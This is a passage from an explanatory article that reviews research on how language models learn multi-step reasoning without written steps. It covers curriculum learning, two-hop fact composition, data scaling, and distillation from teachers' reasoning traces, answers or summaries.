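It then had to add them in one step, and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. Writing the running totals 38,700, 41,900, 42,140, 42,260 and 42,269 would have required only one addition at a time. The failure fits the theorems about traces, which apply only when every step is easy to learn.

### Starting with easier problems

There are ways other than showing the steps to help a network that fails on answers alone. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose the next step of a proof without writing anything first. The proofs use rules such as "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", with invented words in place of the real ones. Several chains of rules may start from the same fact, but only one leads to the goal. A problem's difficulty depends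 on its lookahead, the number of steps the model must search before it can tell which chain is right.

The curriculum limited the lookahead to 8 at first, then 16, then 24 and so on. The number of invented words grew along with the lookahead. The model moved to the next stage when it reached 98% accuracy. The comparison model trained on the full range of difficulties from the start, with the same amount of computation.

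Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, reached 98% accuracy on lookaheads of up to 256 with the curriculum and about 45% without it. On lookaheads of up to 128, both methods reached 98%, but the curriculum needed less than half the computation. Neither method showed the model any written steps. As in the two-chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues, the answers to short problems helped the model learn the long ones.

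Difficulty had to increase gradually. When the lookahead rose by 64 at each stage, training stalled at 128. Progress also slowed as training continued, and Huang and colleagues fitted curves to estimate a maximum lookahead for each model. For Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion weights, the estimates are 51, 82 and 235. These limits are extrapolations, and they do not show that the problem itself is hard to learn. A standard search program finds the right chain quickly without training.

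### Combining two facts

A language model may correctly answer who Russ's spouse is (Hay) and where Hay was born, yet fail to answer where Russ's spouse was born. Researchers call this last question a two-hop question because it requires looking up one fact and using it to look up another. When the model writes out the intermediate step, it first names Hay and then gives the city.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with 693 invented couples and birthplaces. For 450 of them, the training data included the two separate facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without the written step. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The researchers then asked two-hop questions about this second group.

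All four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, recalled the separate facts and did well on questions that combined them when they wrote down the intermediate name. When they did not write it down, their accuracy was no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the models represent "Hay" differently as the answer to one question and as the subject of another, and that writing the name down turns the answer into a new subject.

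They tried to fix this by adding a training target that encouraged the model to represent the spouse internally, much like the running value in multiplication. The model learned to do this for the couples whose two-hop questions were in its training data, but not for the others. Forcing the model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second did not help either.

But the result depended on how the models had learned the facts. In another experiment, only the first fact was invented, such as a person's favourite programming language. The second was a real one from the model's earlier training, such as who created that language. Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly without writing out the intermediate step. It knew over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined the facts it knew.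 The model also had some success when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the question itself. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn that failures in artificial experiments may not reveal a basic limitation.

Two later papers give more detail about what goes wrong:

- Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that combination fails even when a model recalls 97% of single facts. Training on texts that combine facts about certain people helped with new questions about those people, but never with questions about anyone else.
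- *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) supports the explanation that models store a fact mainly as an answer. After "this book was written by", the author was among Qwen2.5-7B's ten likeliest next words for 78% of the books tested. At the point where the model needs the author in "the person who wrote this book died in", the same test found the author at most 0.1% of the time.

Rewriting a fact in a form that the model can use at that point raised two-hop accuracy from 75% to 89%, while ordinary training on the same text lowered it to 57%. Storing a fact differently can therefore make up for some of the missing written steps. The improvement does not carry over to other facts, so each one has to be rewritten separately.

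### More data instead of written steps

Models can also learn to combine facts when trained on answers alone, if they see enough questions. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small transformers from scratch on facts about 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as "instructor". The training data contained every fact and some of the multi-hop questions and their answers. The table gives the smallest training set they tested that produced at least 80% accuracy on new questions.

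| Facts to combine | Possible questions | Training questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100% |

With half as many training questions, accuracy was only 4.9% for three facts and 6.3% for four. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of facts. The three rows are consistent with that conclusion, but they don't show how the requirement grows for longer chains. The share of possible questions that the model had to see fell from half to an eighth.

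The variety of relations seems to cause most of the difficulty. When every four-fact question used the same first two relations, 20,000 training questions were enough. Starting with shorter questions also reduced the amount of data needed, but did not stop it from growing. These experiments do not test the hardness theorems either, because a program that looks up one fact after another can answer all the questions without any training examples.

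Large language models have become better at combining facts without writing out the steps. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested several models on questions about real facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died.

| Model | Two-hop accuracy | Three-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
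| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. Without the added numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. The experiment compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it shows that the ability has improved but not which part of training was responsible.

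Written steps help only if the model can carry out each one. In *Omanic* (2026), models that answered immediately got only about 60% of multi-hop questions right, even when they got every individual fact right. Writing out the steps helped less as models got more of the individual facts wrong, and didn't help at all when they got three wrong.

### Training one model on another's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) gave a single teacher, Qwen3-235B, the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. One group of students trained on the reasoning traces and answers, and the other on the answers the teacher gave with reasoning off. The table shows the students' average scores after training on 1.3 million general examples.

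| Student's weights | Open-ended mathematics: answers | Open-ended mathematics: traces | General multiple choice: answers | General multiple choice: traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

Students trained on traces usually did better than students of the same size trained on answers, especially in mathematics. But traces are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers, so training on them takes more computation. In open-ended mathematics, a student with 7 billion weights trained on answers did about as well as one with 1.5 billion trained on traces, and took less computation to train. Over most of the range that Boizard and colleagues tested, using the extra computation to train a larger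 student on answers worked at least as well as using traces.

The comparison keeps the teacher and the prompts the same, but it does not isolate the effect of seeing the steps. The teacher may give better answers when it reasons first, and its ordinary answers may already include some intermediate steps. Students trained on reasoning traces also write them when tested, so they use more computation per answer.

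*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) includes a comparison that also covers summaries. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, whose full reasoning traces are visible. The students were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tests were MATH500, which contains competition problems, and JEEBench, which contains problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

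| Student's further training | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 17.2% |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0% | 24.0% | 45.8% | 18.2% |
| Full traces and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

Full traces gave the best results on both tests, and summaries were only slightly better than answers. But training on answers made Qwen worse than before training, so most of the advantage of traces on MATH500 came from avoiding this damage. On a programming test, Llama got worse with all three kinds of training data. The "answers" were often short worked solutions, so even the answer data included some intermediate steps.

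Training on reasoning traces can help a model learn practical tasks, but more reasoning is not always better. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a student model to carry out tasks on websites. Its success rate rose from 31.0% to 41.5%, and the reasoning traces accounted for part of the gain. The teacher model completed more tasks when they limited its reasoning, so they used its shorter traces.

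None of these studies compares final answers alone with complete traces while keeping everything else the same. They also have little bearing on the hardness theorems, because the students had already trained on large amounts of text, which probably included many worked solutions, and nobody has defined a class of functions that contains the teacher. The results show only how well particular students learned from a limited number of examples.

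Many developers of commercial models hide the full traces and show users a short summary. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers do this because competitors could train their own models on the traces, a form of distillation, and because the traces might reveal confidential instructions or private information. They mention that Anthropic accused several competing laboratories of large-scale distillation in February 2026. These reasons come from the researchers, not the developers, and the researchers add that nobody outside the companies knows whether the summaries are meant to hinder distillation. When they trained Qwen on the answers of GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces are hidden, it scored 68.4% on MATH500. Adding GPT-5.4 mini's summaries to the training data lowered the score to 19.8%.
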